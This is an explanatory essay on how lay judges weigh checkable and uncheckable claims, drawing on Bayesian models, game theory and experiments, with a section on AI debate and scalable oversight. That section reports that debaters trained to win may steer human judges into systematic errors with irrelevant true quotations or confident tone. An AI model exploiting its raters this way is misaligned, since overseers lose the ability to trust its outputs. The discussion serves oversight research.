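# How Lay Judges Weigh Verifiable and Unverifiable Arguments When Each Side Has Both

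## What makes an argument verifiable, and when are the sides mixed?

People who settle disputes often know less about the subject than the people arguing in front of them. A juror hears two forensic chemists disagree, and a contractor who rates a chatbot's answers compares two explanations of a tax rule without being a tax lawyer. Both are lay judges, people who must decide between sides without expert knowledge. Each side has an advocate, human or AI, who argues for a fixed position. The judge can check some of the advocates' claims by reading a document or redoing a sum, but must decide whether to trust them on the rest. Legal scholars, psychologists, economists and computer scientists have studied how people combine the two kinds of claim and how they should.

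### A dispute over a deposit

Suppose a landlord wants to keep part of a former tenant's deposit because of a burn on the kitchen worktop. The landlord has two dated photographs. The worktop looks clean in the one taken ten days before the tenant moved in, but has a burn beside the hob in the one taken the day after the tenant left. The landlord also says that the tenant admitted on the telephone to putting a hot pan there.

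The tenant replies that the burn was already there, and has an inventory that both of them signed on moving-in day, with the entry "worktop: marked". The tenant also says the letting agent promised by telephone that nobody would charge for the worktop, since the landlord meant to replace it anyway. Nobody recorded the call, and the agent has left the firm and does not answer letters. The judge is a volunteer adjudicator with one afternoon for the case.

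### Checkable by whom?

A claim is verifiable, or checkable, if this judge could confirm or refute it with the time, access and skill available. It is unverifiable if this judge could not, whether or not someone else could. The tenant knows perfectly well what passed on the telephone, but that is no help to the adjudicator. A checked claim is a verifiable claim that somebody has in fact tested, with the result known to the judge. An adjudicator who never looks at the dates stored in the photograph files has a checkable claim in hand and no checked one. (Game theorists have related terms: "hard evidence" for a message that the sender can prove, "cheap talk" for one that costs nothing to send and proves nothing.)

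Researchers who classify arguments by computer usually define verifiability without reference to a particular judge. In *Identifying Appropriate Support for Propositions in Online User Comments*, Park and Cardie (2014) call a proposition verifiable if objective evidence could prove or disprove it, even if nobody has that evidence. They applied this definition to public comments on two proposed US regulations, one about airline passengers and one about mortgages. Of the 8,770 propositions that belonged to an argument, 6,146 (70%) were unverifiable even by this broad definition, most of them opinions, suggestions and predictions. Another 1,267 (14%) concerned the writer's own life, such as "The flight attendant yelled at the passengers." Park and Cardie count that sentence as verifiable, but grant that the writer could hardly prove it without a recording. An official reading the comment can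 check it no better than an opinion. If only propositions the official can check count as verifiable, the unverifiable share rises to as much as 85%, or a little less if some writers can produce documents.

*CLIMATE-FEVER* (2020), a collection of climate claims for testing fact-checking software, comes closer to a relative definition. It counts a claim as verifiable if a search of a given body of documents would probably turn up evidence for or against it, so the claim's status can change with the documents searched.

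A person with access to the sources can still check a claim badly. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) includes this possibility in a mathematical model of someone who questions an AI system about a claim. The model separates two error rates: how often a check passes a false claim, and how often the person carries out the check wrongly. The paper's example is a conference organizer who wants to know whether a schedule is free of clashes. If the schedule has to meet *J* requirements and the organizer checks one at random, a faulty schedule fails the check with probability at least 1/*J*. With 50 requirements and a single clash, that probability is 2%, and checking twenty different requirements raises it to 40%. But an organizer who gets each comparison right 98% of the time has only about a two-in-three chance of completing all twenty without a mistake,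 and a mistake can lead them to reject a sound schedule.

Verifiable arguments differ in how long they take to check and how likely the check is to go wrong. The adjudicator can read the inventory in a minute and is unlikely to misread it. Confirming that the date on a photograph is genuine takes longer and may fail, since anyone can reset a camera's clock.

More detailed claims are also easier to verify. *AFaCTA* (2024), which presents a tool that uses language models to help identify factual claims in political speech, gives "Birmingham is small" as an example of a sentence nobody can check, because it sets no standard of smallness. "There was a burn beside the hob on 1 March" is easier to check than "The kitchen was in poor condition" for the same reason. People sometimes disagree about whether a claim is verifiable. Park and Cardie's two annotators reached an agreement of 0.73 on a scale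 where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. They had trouble with sentences like "Airlines have to provide compensation for both fees and lost bags", which could be a report of the law or an opinion about what airlines owe.

### Truth, relevance and strength

Whether a claim can be checked is a separate question from whether it is true, though the two are easy to confuse. Park and Cardie's examples of verifiable propositions include "Peanuts do not kill people", which is false, as people with severe allergies have died of eating them. Likewise, the tenant may have made that admission on the telephone, even though the adjudicator can never confirm it.

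The usual measure of relevance and strength is the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable a piece of evidence is if one side is right than if the other is. Suppose the adjudicator thinks that an inventory would have the entry "marked" in eight cases out of ten if the burn was already there, and in two out of ten if it was not, since most worktops have some scratch or other. The entry is then four times as probable on the tenant's account as on the landlord's. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Probabilism* (2021) explains that multiplying the odds before the evidence by this ratio gives the odds after it. An adjudicator who began at even odds should now put them at four to one for the tenant, a probability of 80%. The result depends on the starting odds as much as on the ratio. In one of the encyclopedia's examples, a blood match is certain if the suspect left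 the trace and has a 5% chance of occurring if not, so the ratio is 20. If the suspect had only a 1% chance of being the source beforehand, the match raises it to about 17%.

Evidence that is equally likely under two accounts has a likelihood ratio of 1, so it can't help anyone choose between them, however well verified it is. An English jury convicted Sally Clark of murdering her two infant sons, and an appeal court later overturned the verdict. Nobody disputed that both boys had died, but their deaths were equally certain whether she had killed them or they had died of natural causes, so the deaths alone couldn't show which explanation was right. Evidence that doesn't help choose between one pair of accounts may still help with another. In an example from the legal scholar Ronald Allen, a witness saw the accused driving into a small town before a murder there. The prosecution says the accused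 came to kill, and the defence says the accused came to visit a parent. The sighting fits both stories equally well, yet any court would admit it because it bears on whether the accused was in town at all.

Checkability is also distinct from strength. Bank statements showing that the tenant always paid the rent on time would take two minutes to confirm, but would barely change the odds that the tenant caused a burn. A real admission would come close to settling the case, since few tenants own up to damage they did not do. But the adjudicator has only the landlord's report of an admission, and a landlord who wanted the money might report one even if the tenant had never made it.

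Schum (2013), in *Inference Networks and the Evaluation of Evidence*, separates these matters by giving evidence three credentials: relevance, credibility and inferential force. With Jay Kadane, Schum analysed the case of Sacco and Vanzetti, two anarchists whom Massachusetts executed in 1927 for killing a payroll guard. Of the 395 items of evidence they sorted, 164 bore directly on what the prosecution had to prove. The other 231 were what Schum calls ancillary evidence, which is evidence about the strength or weakness of other evidence. Ancillary evidence gives a judge some help in assessing claims that cannot be checked directly. For example, a telephone bill showing a four-minute call to the tenant's number would rule out one way the landlord's story could be false, though it would not confirm the admission.

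### How the two kinds mix

In some disputes, one side has most of the verifiable arguments. A prosecutor may have a DNA match, for example, while the defendant has a friend who swears that the two of them were together all day. A judge who discounts whatever cannot be checked has more or less chosen a side before weighing anything. That may be the right choice, but the imbalance can also come from the subject and have little to do with who is right. *Argumentation Mining in User-Generated Web Discourse* (2016) applied Park and Cardie's categories to online arguments about several education topics. In arguments about prayer in schools, 73% of the premises were unverifiable, and in arguments about redshirting (starting a child at school a year late), 61% were reports of personal experience.

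The sides in the deposit dispute are mixed because each party relies on both verifiable and unverifiable claims. A general preference for verifiable claims does not settle the dispute, because the photographs and the inventory support opposite sides even with everything else excluded. The adjudicator has to decide how much weight to give the two reported conversations, and whether the landlord should be believed more about the telephone call if the photographs turn out to be genuine.

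| Claim | Side | What the adjudicator can check | What stays on trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs of the worktop | Landlord | The file dates; the burn in the later picture | That the camera's clock was right |
| Admission by telephone | Landlord | At most, that a call took place | What the tenant said |
| Signed inventory | Tenant | Both signatures; the word "marked" | That "marked" meant this burn |
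| Agent's spoken promise | Tenant | At most, that the agent worked there | Whether the agent made it |

A single claim can also be mixed, as the table shows. Park and Cardie's example is "The governor said that he enjoyed it." A recording can settle whether the governor said this, but not whether he enjoyed it. *AFaCTA* gives a similar example from a politician, "I promised that our roads would be the envy of the nation." One can look up a pledge to improve roads, but not "envy of the nation." The tenant's use of the inventory is mixed in the same way. The quotation is accurate, but whoever wrote "marked" may have been thinking of knife scratches. An advocate gains from such a claim if the judge checks the quotation, finds it correct and therefore trusts the interpretation more.

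### Mock juries

Much of the evidence on lay judges comes from research on juries. In *Experimental Research on Jury Decision-Making*, MacCoun (1989) objected that, because juries deliberate in secret, policymakers had based rules for jury trials on untested intuitions about how juries reach verdicts. He argued for mock-jury experiments instead. In a typical experiment, volunteers read a summary of a trial or watch a staged recording. The researcher randomly assigns them to groups and changes one item between the groups, so that some learn of a fingerprint and others of an eyewitness. Each volunteer then gives a verdict or a probability of guilt. If the groups differ by more than chance would produce, the researcher can attribute the difference to that item, since nothing else varied.

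The result may not hold in a courtroom. A mock verdict has no consequences for a defendant, and the volunteers are often students or online workers. They read a few pages instead of hearing days of testimony, which may make the altered item more conspicuous than it would be in a real trial. Many experiments also collect only individual verdicts, whereas real jurors go on to deliberate together, which MacCoun treats as a separate phase from their thinking during the trial. The direction of an effect in such a study is therefore more reliable than its size.

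### AI debate and consultancy

AI developers face the same problem when they train systems on human judgments. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare a model's answers, and training pushes the model towards the kind they prefer. When the model's answers draw on knowledge that its raters lack, the raters are lay judges. Researchers use the term "scalable oversight" for the problem of supervising AI systems on work that the supervisor cannot fully assess.

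One proposed solution is debate, which Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei put forward in 2018. Two AI systems argue for opposing answers and a less capable judge picks the winner, in the hope that each system will expose the other's false claims. The sides are typically mixed, because each debater can offer a few arguments that the judge can check and many that the judge can't. Debate is usually compared with consultancy, in which a single adviser argues for an assigned answer and the judge may ask questions. As Recchia, Mangat and colleagues explain in *Confirmation Bias* (2025), the experimenters assign the correct answer in only half the cases, so a judge who always agrees will be right half the time. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) uses consultancy as a stand-in for training on human feedback, and Zhang and colleagues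 point out that consultancy also resembles the position of an ordinary user, who hears one model's case and no opposing one. Judges have generally done better with debate than with consultancy, though not in every setting.

A judge's verdict can become training data. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) treats debate mainly as a way to label answers for reward. If judges weigh claims wrongly, the model then learns from their mistake. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government research body, lists "systematic human error" as a problem in *Cognitive Science*, the part of its research agenda on human supervision. The raters it describes have limited attention and cognitive biases, and know less about the task than the model they are judging.

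*Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* (Irving, 2025) distinguishes systematic human error from random error. A procedure can average away random error by asking enough questions, but repetition does not remove an error that people make every time. Irving warns that the fraction of questions affected by systematic errors depends on which questions one counts. People may be right about nearly everything they are ordinarily asked, while debaters trained to win steer them towards the unusual cases where they go wrong. Debaters can exploit such errors when arguments mix verifiable and unverifiable claims. If raters are too easily impressed by quotations they can look up, training will favour accurate quotations that don't support the debater's case, and if a confident tone persuades raters to accept claims they cannot look up, training will also favour sounding confident.

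## How should a rational judge weigh claims that cannot be checked?

Judging that a rater is too easily impressed by an accurate quotation or a confident tone requires a standard for how impressed the rater should have been. Philosophers who work with probability have developed one by asking how a report should change a listener's beliefs when the listener is unsure of the source. Economists have developed another by asking what a listener should infer from a speaker who wants a particular answer and knows how the listener will react. Uncheckable claims deserve less weight in the economists' models because the speaker is more calculating.

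### Trust in the source

Anyone who hears a surprising claim should revise their opinion of both the claim and the person who made it. Merdes, von Sydow and Hahn (2020), in *Formal models of source reliability*, give the example of Anna, who believes that vaccines do not cause autism and reads a post by a distant acquaintance who says they do. Anna should trust the acquaintance less. She should also become less sure that vaccines do not cause autism, especially if she thought highly of the acquaintance before reading the post. Her trust is an estimate of source reliability, the probability that a source's claims are true.

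Bovens and Hartmann (2002), in *Bayesian Networks and the Problem of Unreliable Instruments*, proposed a model that makes both revisions at once. They designed it for scientific instruments, but it applies equally to witnesses. A reliable source reports a claim if it is true and never if it is false. An unreliable source is a randomizer, which makes the report with some fixed probability *a* whatever the truth. The judge does not know which kind of source this is. Let *h* be the probability of the claim before the report, and *r* the probability that the source is reliable. In the simplest version of the model, Bayes' rule gives these values after the report:

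- Probability that the claim is true: *h*(*r* + *a*(1 − *r*)) / (*hr* + *a*(1 − *r*))
- Probability that the source is reliable: *hr* / (*hr* + *a*(1 − *r*))

The denominator is the total chance of hearing the report, either from a reliable source because the claim is true or from an unreliable source whether or not it is true.

Suppose the adjudicator in the deposit dispute starts with a 10% chance that the tenant made an admission on the telephone and a 50% chance that the landlord is reliable. Suppose also that *a*, the chance that an unreliable source would make the claim whether or not it was true, is 0.5. The landlord's report raises the probability of an admission to 25% but lowers the probability that the landlord is reliable to 17%. If the initial probability of an admission had been 50%, the report would have raised it to 75% and left trust in the landlord at 50%. A report raises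 trust in its source only if the claim's initial probability was higher than *a*.

An unreliable landlord who wants the money and is willing to lie will report an admission nearly every time rather than at random, so *a* should be close to 1. At that value, the report raises the probability of an admission only from 10% to 18%, and trust falls to 9%. Claveau, in *The Independence Condition in the Variety-of-Evidence Thesis*, also objects to treating unreliable sources as randomizers. Bovens and Hartmann had used their model to challenge the common view that varied evidence supports a hypothesis better than more evidence of the same kind. Claveau shows that the common view holds if unreliable sources are systematically biased, although it needs qualifying when sources can be partly independent. Advocates are biased sources, so a landlord who repeats the story in three letters adds no evidence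 for it.

The model handles checking through what Bovens and Hartmann call calibration. In their example, an archaeologist tests a doubtful technique for dating artefacts on objects that have their dates chiselled into them. With *h*, *r* and *a* all at 0.5, two correct results raise trust in the technique from 50% to 80%. Belief in a date that the technique gave for some other object then rises from 75% to 90%, although nobody has checked that date. This is spillover, the effect of a checked claim on belief in unchecked claims.

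The archaeologist learns something because a source answering at random would get both dates right only a quarter of the time. An advocate who asserts everything favourable will pass any test made up of true statements, so a judge who confirms facts that were never in doubt should trust the advocate no more than before. Checking a source against a doubtful standard can even lower belief in the hypothesis. In Bovens and Hartmann's analysis, this can happen when two suspect instruments agree on implausible results, because the most likely explanation is that neither works.

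A judge with no known answers can only compare the source's reports with existing beliefs, as Anna did. Merdes and colleagues tested this approach with simulated judges who began undecided about a claim, trusted the source at about two-thirds, and heard ten reports from it. Some judges followed Bovens and Hartmann's model, and others followed one by the philosopher Erik Olsson, which allows for a source that lies systematically. Neither group was much more accurate than judges who never revised their trust. Even the judges using Olsson's model failed to recognize a systematic liar, because its ten reports agreed with each other just as an honest source's would. Judges who knew beforehand how often such claims are true did better in some conditions, but still made many errors with unreliable sources. A checked claim gives the judge evidence about the source that doesn't depend on the judge's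 own opinion.

### A worked example

An advocate asserts two independent claims, each true with probability 0.5. With probability 0.5 the advocate is honest and asserts both only if both are true. Otherwise the advocate is dishonest and asserts both regardless. (This is Bovens and Hartmann's model with *a* at its limit of 1, applied to the two claims jointly.)

Suppose there are 80 such advocates, 40 honest and 40 dishonest. In each group, both claims are true for ten advocates, only the first for ten, only the second for ten, and neither for ten. Ten honest advocates and all 40 dishonest ones assert both claims, so the judge hears both claims from 50 advocates, 20% of whom are honest. The first claim is true for the ten honest advocates and 20 of the dishonest ones, or 30 of the 50 (0.60). The second claim is also true for 30 of the 50.

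Now suppose the judge chooses the first claim to check. It is true for 30 advocates, ten of them honest, so the probability that the advocate is honest rises to one in three. The second claim is true for those ten and for ten of the other 20, so its probability is 20 out of 30, or 0.67. If the first claim is false, the advocate must be dishonest, and the probability of the second claim falls to 0.50, where it was before anyone spoke. It falls no further because a dishonest advocate's claims are not evidence either way.

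The advocate may instead have verification control, the power to choose which claim gets checked. A dishonest advocate will then show a true claim whenever there is one. All ten honest advocates pass the check, and so do 30 of the 40 dishonest ones. Among the 40 advocates who pass, the unchecked claim is true for the ten honest ones and for the ten dishonest ones who have two true claims, so its probability of being true is 20/40, or 0.50, lower than before the check.

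| Who picks, and the result | Probability that the advocate is honest | Probability that the other claim is true |
|---|---|---|
| No check yet | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| Judge picks; confirmed | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| Judge picks; refuted | 0 | 0.50 |
| Advocate picks; confirmed | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| Advocate picks; refuted | 0 | 0 |

Trust in the advocate rises slightly, from 0.20 to 0.25, when the claim the advocate chose to show is confirmed. But the other claim is the one the advocate preferred not to show. Its probability drops to 0.40 as soon as the advocate makes that choice, and the confirmation reverses only part of the drop.

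The difference matters if the judge should find for the advocate only when both claims are true. A judge who can't check a claim does best to reject all 50 advocates, which is wrong for 20 of them. A judge who picks which claim to check and accepts the 30 advocates who pass makes 10 mistakes. If the advocates pick, 40 pass but only 20 of them should win, so accepting or rejecting all 40 leads to 20 mistakes.

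Real disputes differ from the example in several ways. Honest people make mistakes, so one refuted claim should usually not end all trust in the person who made it. People can also be honest about one thing and not another. A landlord who would never alter a photograph might still embellish an account of a telephone call. And the claims are seldom independent. If the worktop was clean before the tenancy and burnt after it, the tenant probably caused the burn and is more likely to have admitted it, whatever the adjudicator thinks of the landlord's character. Genuine photographs showing this are therefore a good reason to believe the landlord more about the call. The landlord's honesty in producing them is a much weaker reason, because the landlord chose them knowing that anyone could look up the dates, and a liar with genuine photographs would have produced them too.

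### Talk that costs nothing

In the worked example, an assertion that nobody could check raised the probability of each claim from 0.50 to 0.60, but only because half the advocates would not lie. Game theorists usually drop that assumption. In the standard model of cheap talk, which Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel published in 1982, an informed sender gives a message to a receiver, who then takes an action that affects them both. The message itself doesn't directly affect either of them. The receiver learns some information from it if their interests are close enough.

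An advocate, however, wants the same verdict whatever the truth. *Communication with Partially Verifiable Information* (Burdea, Montero and Sefton, 2023) describes a game in which every sender wants to be accepted and the receiver wants to accept only the good ones. In equilibrium the messages carry no information, because if some wording persuaded receivers, every sender would use it, true or not, and receivers would learn to ignore it. Receivers can do no better than decide on the probabilities they started with. On this reasoning, the landlord's report of an admission and the tenant's report of a promise both have a likelihood ratio of 1, and the adjudicator should set both aside.

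This is too severe for most disputes, because some people dislike lying even when it would help them, and senders in laboratory experiments tell the truth more often than the theory predicts. There may also be penalties for lying to a tribunal, which give advocates another reason to be truthful. But a judge who gives weight to an uncheckable claim is relying on an estimate of how many people in the advocate's position would lie, and one case offers little evidence about that.

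### What silence gives away

When claims can be checked, a judge can learn from what an advocate leaves out. The argument goes back to Sanford Grossman's work of 1981 and to Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News* (1981). Suppose ten landlords have inspectors' reports rating their flats from 1 to 10, each with a different score, and a prospective tenant will offer rent in proportion to the score they expect. If nobody shows a report, the tenant expects 5.5, so landlords with a 6 or better will show theirs. Silence now means a score between 1 and 5, with an average of 3, so the landlords with a 4 or a 5 show theirs as well. The average for those still silent drops to 2, so the landlord with a 3 shows theirs, and then to 1.5, so the landlord with a 2 does too. Only the landlord with a 1 has no reason to show the report, so the tenant can infer that silence means a 1. Economists call this unravelling.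 A judge who follows the same reasoning will assume that a missing document is as bad as it could be for the side withholding it.

The argument works only if everyone knows the advocate has the evidence. If the judge thinks there may be none, an advocate who hides bad evidence can look like one who has none, and Burdea and colleagues note that full disclosure is then impossible. The landlord's failure to produce a recording of the call means little, because hardly anyone records calls. Failing to produce a telephone bill is more suspicious, because most people can get one from their provider in a few minutes.

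The judge's response also has to be finely adjustable, like the rent in the example, but many judges can only say yes or no. Titova and Zhang (2025), in *Persuasion with Verifiable Information*, point out that a seller with an excellent product may not mind being taken for a slightly worse one if the customer buys either way. Shishkin, Titova and Zhang (2026), in *Withholding Verifiable Information*, give an example in which quality is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, and the buyer buys only if the expected quality is at least 0.75. Every seller with quality above 0.5 can prove that it is above 0.5 and disclose nothing more. The average quality in this group is exactly 0.75, so the buyer buys, although half of these sellers would have lost the sale if the buyer had known their true quality. Sellers above 0.75 gain nothing by proving more. Full disclosure is also an equilibrium,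 but the theory doesn't guarantee that the parties will settle on it.

When evidence proves only part of the truth, a judge must also decide how generously to read it. *Covert learning and disclosure* (Escudé, 2026) studies a sender who investigates in secret and then reports. In one example, the judge initially thinks the sender's case is 25% likely to be true, and the sender can present a document proving that the probability is at least 50%. If the judge read the document as meaning 80%, the sender could, without the judge knowing, run a less demanding investigation that produces the document 50% of the time instead of 31%. The only stable reading is therefore the most sceptical one, in which the judge takes the document to mean exactly 50%.

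The tenant's inventory proves that the worktop had some kind of mark. Under Escudé's reasoning, the adjudicator need not assume it was a knife scratch, because both parties signed the inventory before the dispute, so neither could have chosen the wording with this burn in mind. The adjudicator should apply the sceptical reading to a surveyor's letter that the tenant commissioned last week, which states that the damage "may predate the tenancy".

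### Rival advocates

A judge who hears both sides may not need to infer anything from what one side leaves out. In *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, Milgrom and Roberts (1985) studied decisions in which several parties with a stake can supply verifiable information. Gentzkow and Kamenica's summary is that full disclosure requires somebody to want the truth known, whatever it is. Opposed advocates seem to meet this condition almost by definition, since any fact that hurts one side helps the other. For example, if the landlord leaves out the inventory because it helps the tenant, the tenant will present it.

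The condition is harder to meet because the party who wants the fact known must also be able to prove it. If the landlord has the only copy of a repair bill from before the tenancy, the tenant may not know that it exists. Both sides may also prefer to keep a fact quiet, as when the flat was let without a licence and the tenant knew it. Advocates also usually have limited time. In *A Game Theoretic Approach to the Pragmatics of Debate*, Glazer and Rubinstein analyse debates in which one side argues first and the other may respond before the listener decides. They observe that people in debates often mean more than they literally say. An opponent who attacks only the weakest of three documents may lead the judge to think the other two are sound.

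None of this works for claims that nobody can check. The landlord says there was an admission on the telephone and the tenant denies it, and each would say the same whatever had happened. Adding a second advocate brings out more documents but gives the judge no new way to assess the call. When each side has both kinds of claim, competition between advocates should therefore help mostly with the checkable ones.

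### The best use of a single check

A judge's verification budget, the number of claims they can check before deciding, is usually smaller than the number of claims made. In *On Optimal Rules of Persuasion*, Glazer and Rubinstein (2004) take the simplest case, with two facts, of which the judge can check one. An applicant describes their performance in two previous jobs, and the employer has time to call only one of the former employers. Each performance has a score from 0 to 1, with every score equally likely, and the employer wants to hire only if the two scores add up to at least 1. Every applicant wants the job and will say whatever helps.

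If the employer ignores what applicants say, calls the first former employer and hires anyone who scored at least 0.5 there, the decision is wrong a quarter of the time. Letting the applicant choose which job to check, and hiring only if the score there is at least two-thirds, reduces the error rate to one in six. This rule wrongly rejects someone with two scores of 0.6 and wrongly hires someone with 0.7 and 0.1, but no other rule makes fewer errors.

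Glazer and Rubinstein prove this by comparing applicants in groups of three. Each group has one deserving applicant and two undeserving ones, one with the same score as the deserving applicant in the first job and one with the same score in the second. If the employer hears the deserving applicant's account and checks the first job, the undeserving applicant who shares that score can give the same account and pass. If the employer checks the second job, the other undeserving applicant can do the same. If the employer checks neither, either the deserving applicant is rejected or both undeserving ones are accepted. Under any rule, the three applicants' probabilities of error add up to at least 1. Glazer and Rubinstein then sort half of all possible applicants into such groups, with nobody in more than one. Any rule must therefore go wrong for at least a third of that half, which is one in six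 of all applicants.

A judge can sometimes do better by choosing at random which claim to check. In another of their examples, a lawyer tells a judge that two witnesses gave conflicting testimony, and the judge can investigate only one. The judge can't tell from one testimony alone whether the two conflict. But a lawyer whose witnesses agree has to misdescribe one of them, so a judge who hears the lawyer's account and then tosses a coin to decide which witness to investigate will catch the lie half the time. If each testimony can take ten equally likely forms, random checking gives an average of five errors across the 100 combinations, while the best rule without randomness gives nine. The lawyer's unverified account is useful because it commits the lawyer to details that the judge might check.

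In a second paper, *A study in the pragmatics of persuasion*, Glazer and Rubinstein (2006) let the speaker choose the evidence. If someone who wants you to expect candidate A to win names three of the ten voters as A's supporters, you should suspect they chose those three deliberately. For the same reason, a weak argument can count against the side that offers it. A judge can limit such selection by deciding in advance which evidence will count. Suppose five facts are each equally likely to favour the speaker or not, the judge should accept if at least three do, and the speaker has time to show only two. A judge who accepts any two favourable facts is wrong in 10 of the 32 possible cases. The best rule divides the facts into a group of three and a group of two, and accepts only if the speaker shows two favourable facts from the same group. Any speaker with at least three favourable facts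 can do this, so the judge never rejects a speaker who should be accepted. The judge wrongly accepts in only four cases.

The same device fixes the problem in the worked example. If the judge announces beforehand that only proof of the first claim will count, the mistakes fall from 20 to 10 even though the advocate chooses what to show, just as they did when the judge chose. In the job example, too, the two-thirds rule works equally well whether the judge or the advocate chooses what is checked. But a judge who lets the advocate choose can't check at random, which matters in cases like that of the two witnesses.

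A rule announced beforehand is useful only if the judge will stick to it. Glazer and Rubinstein show in both papers that the judge has no reason to abandon the best rule after hearing the speaker, provided the speaker behaves as the equilibrium requires. The 2006 result applies when the judge can only accept or reject, and it can fail when there are three options. An adjudicator who can award all of a deposit, half of it or none might therefore announce a strict rule but find, after hearing a case, that a more lenient award looks right, and the rule will not deter landlords who expect this.

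These rules also assume that the check is never wrong, the speaker knows all the facts, and the judge knows how likely each combination of facts is. The two-thirds threshold would change if good references were more common than bad ones, and a volunteer with one afternoon has no statistics on worktops. One of the 2004 results requires much less information. With two facts and one check, a judge who knows only what share of speakers deserve to win can keep the error rate to one in three or less. If that share is below a third, the judge rejects everyone. Otherwise, the judge asks each speaker for a full account, checks one of the two facts at random, and accepts if that fact matches the account.

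## What do people do when only part of a message can be checked?

Glazer and Rubinstein's rules assume that advocates lie whenever it helps them and that everyone works out the best response. Burdea and colleagues tested how students behave in that situation. The person deciding hears two claims and can learn the truth about only one. As far as Burdea and colleagues know, theirs is the first experiment to combine cheap talk with hard evidence.

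### The two-card game

The sender, who plays the advocate, receives a blue card and an orange card, each with a number from 1 to 9. The hand is good if the numbers add up to at least 11. The sender tells the receiver, who plays the judge, what both cards are, and may lie about either. The receiver then accepts or rejects the hand, and earns a point for accepting a good one or rejecting a bad one. The sender earns a point whenever the receiver accepts. Each point is worth 50 pence.

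The 540 students, all from the University of Nottingham, each played one of three versions for 30 rounds, with partners changing at random. In the first version, the receiver saw neither card. In the second, the receiver heard both claims and then chose one card to look at. In the third, the sender chose which card to show. Half the groups played with a threshold of 9 instead of 11, which made about two-thirds of hands good. At the end of every round, both players saw the real cards.

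| | No card seen | Receiver picks the card | Sender picks the card |
|---|---|---|---|
| Receiver's average payoff, threshold 11 | 0.52 | 0.78 | 0.77 |
| Receiver's average payoff, threshold 9 | 0.64 | 0.87 | 0.83 |
| Good hands reported truthfully (threshold 11) | 81% | 92% | 85% |
| Bad hands reported truthfully (threshold 11) | 12% | 19% | 20% |
| Receiver made the best reply (threshold 11) | 56% | 81% | 83% |

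The payoff is the share of rounds in which the receiver decided correctly. The best reply is the decision that would have been correct most often, given how the senders in the experiment behaved.

Receivers who saw no card did slightly worse than they would have by ignoring the senders. At a threshold of 11, most hands are bad, so rejecting every sender would have been right 56% of the time, while these receivers were right 52% of the time. But the messages were informative because some senders admitted to a bad hand, and a receiver who made the best use of the messages would have been right 63% of the time.

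Seeing one card raised receivers' scores by about 25 percentage points. Honesty about bad hands rose only from 12% to 19% or 20%, a difference small enough to be chance, but the lies became more predictable. Senders claimed that a bad hand totalled exactly 11 in 22% of cases when the receiver would see nothing, 42% when the receiver would pick the card to see, and 35% when the sender would pick it. A sender who plans to show a 6, their best card, can hardly claim that the hidden card is a 9, because the receiver would wonder why they didn't show the 9. The only good hands they can believably claim are a 6 and a 5, or two 6s.

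### What receivers paid attention to

Senders who chose which card to show nearly always showed the higher one (96% of the time when they claimed a good hand and the cards differed). With an 8 and a 2, which make a bad hand, a typical sender showed the 8 and claimed that the other card was a 3. Receivers in this version relied mainly on the card they saw. They nearly always accepted an 8 or a 9 and usually rejected low cards, but they accepted a 6 more than 40% of the time, even though rejecting it would have paid better.

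Receivers who chose which card to check behaved more like auditors. When the sender's two claims differed, they checked the higher one only 65% of the time, and none of them did so every time. The card differed from the sender's claim in 30% of cases, and receivers then rejected the hand 95% of the time. If the claim was true, they usually accepted the hand, even when the card was low.

Some of this leniency was sensible. If a sender chooses to show a 5, the other card is almost certainly a 5 or lower, so the hand is very unlikely to reach 11. If the receiver picks the card and finds a 5, the other could still be a 9. Receivers were more lenient towards low cards than this justified, but the mistake cost them little.

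Burdea and colleagues also estimated how much each part of the message affected the decision when the sender claimed a good hand. Each extra point on the visible card raised the chance of acceptance by 24 percentage points if the sender had picked the card and by 11 if the receiver had. Receivers who had picked the card also gave some credit to the sender's claim about the unseen one, with each extra point claimed raising the chance of acceptance by about 6 percentage points. That claim had no detectable effect when the sender had picked.

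### Why it mattered so little who picked

The two ways of choosing a card led to different mistakes. Of the 1,440 hands dealt in each version at a threshold of 11, 218 were bad but included a card of 7 or more. Receivers accepted 68% of these when the sender picked the card and 44% when they picked it themselves, so they made about 52 fewer mistakes when they picked. Another 591 hands were bad and had no card that high. When the sender picked, the best card revealed that the hand was bad, and receivers accepted only 14%. When receivers picked, they accepted 23%, which meant about 53 more mistakes. They did slightly better with good hands when they picked, which accounts for most of the small difference in the overall scores.

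Control may still help receivers. Each version had only eight independent groups of players at each threshold, which may have been too few to detect a modest advantage. At a threshold of 9, receivers did score four points higher when they picked. Burdea and colleagues also warn that leaving the choice to the sender may do more harm when claims and evidence are more complicated than two numbers.

Receivers would have done better with a simple rule in each version. When the sender picks the card to be seen, the receiver accepts only if the sender claims a good hand and the card is at least a 7. When the receiver picks, they check the higher claim and accept only if it is true, the card is at least a 7 and the sender claims a good hand. Against the senders in the experiment, each rule would have earned more than 99% of the best possible score, five to seven percentage points more than receivers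 achieved. Both are versions of Glazer and Rubinstein's two-thirds rule, under which a high claim about the unseen card earns no credit. The receiver uses that claim only to identify senders who admit to a bad hand, and more than 98% of such admissions were true.

### When the sender can say nothing

Senders in the two-card game had to make a claim about both cards, but in many disputes an advocate can leave something out. Fréchette, Lizzeri and Perego (2019), in *Rules and Commitment in Communication*, compared senders who could lie with senders who could only tell the truth or withhold it. The computer drew a ball from an urn with one red ball and two blue ones. The receiver won $2 for guessing its colour, and the sender won $2 if the receiver guessed red. In both the unverifiable and verifiable versions, the sender could report a colour or send a blank message, but in the verifiable version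 any colour reported had to be correct.

The experiment with 384 students also tested the effect of commitment. Senders announced a reporting plan before they saw the ball, and the plan had a 20%, 80% or 100% chance of being binding. Fréchette and colleagues measured how informative the messages were by the correlation between the ball's colour and the guess that an ideal reasoner would make, where 1 means the guess is always right and 0 means the message is no help. When the plan had a 20% chance of being binding, the correlation was 0.90 for verifiable messages, close to the predicted 1, and 0.00 for unverifiable ones, as predicted.

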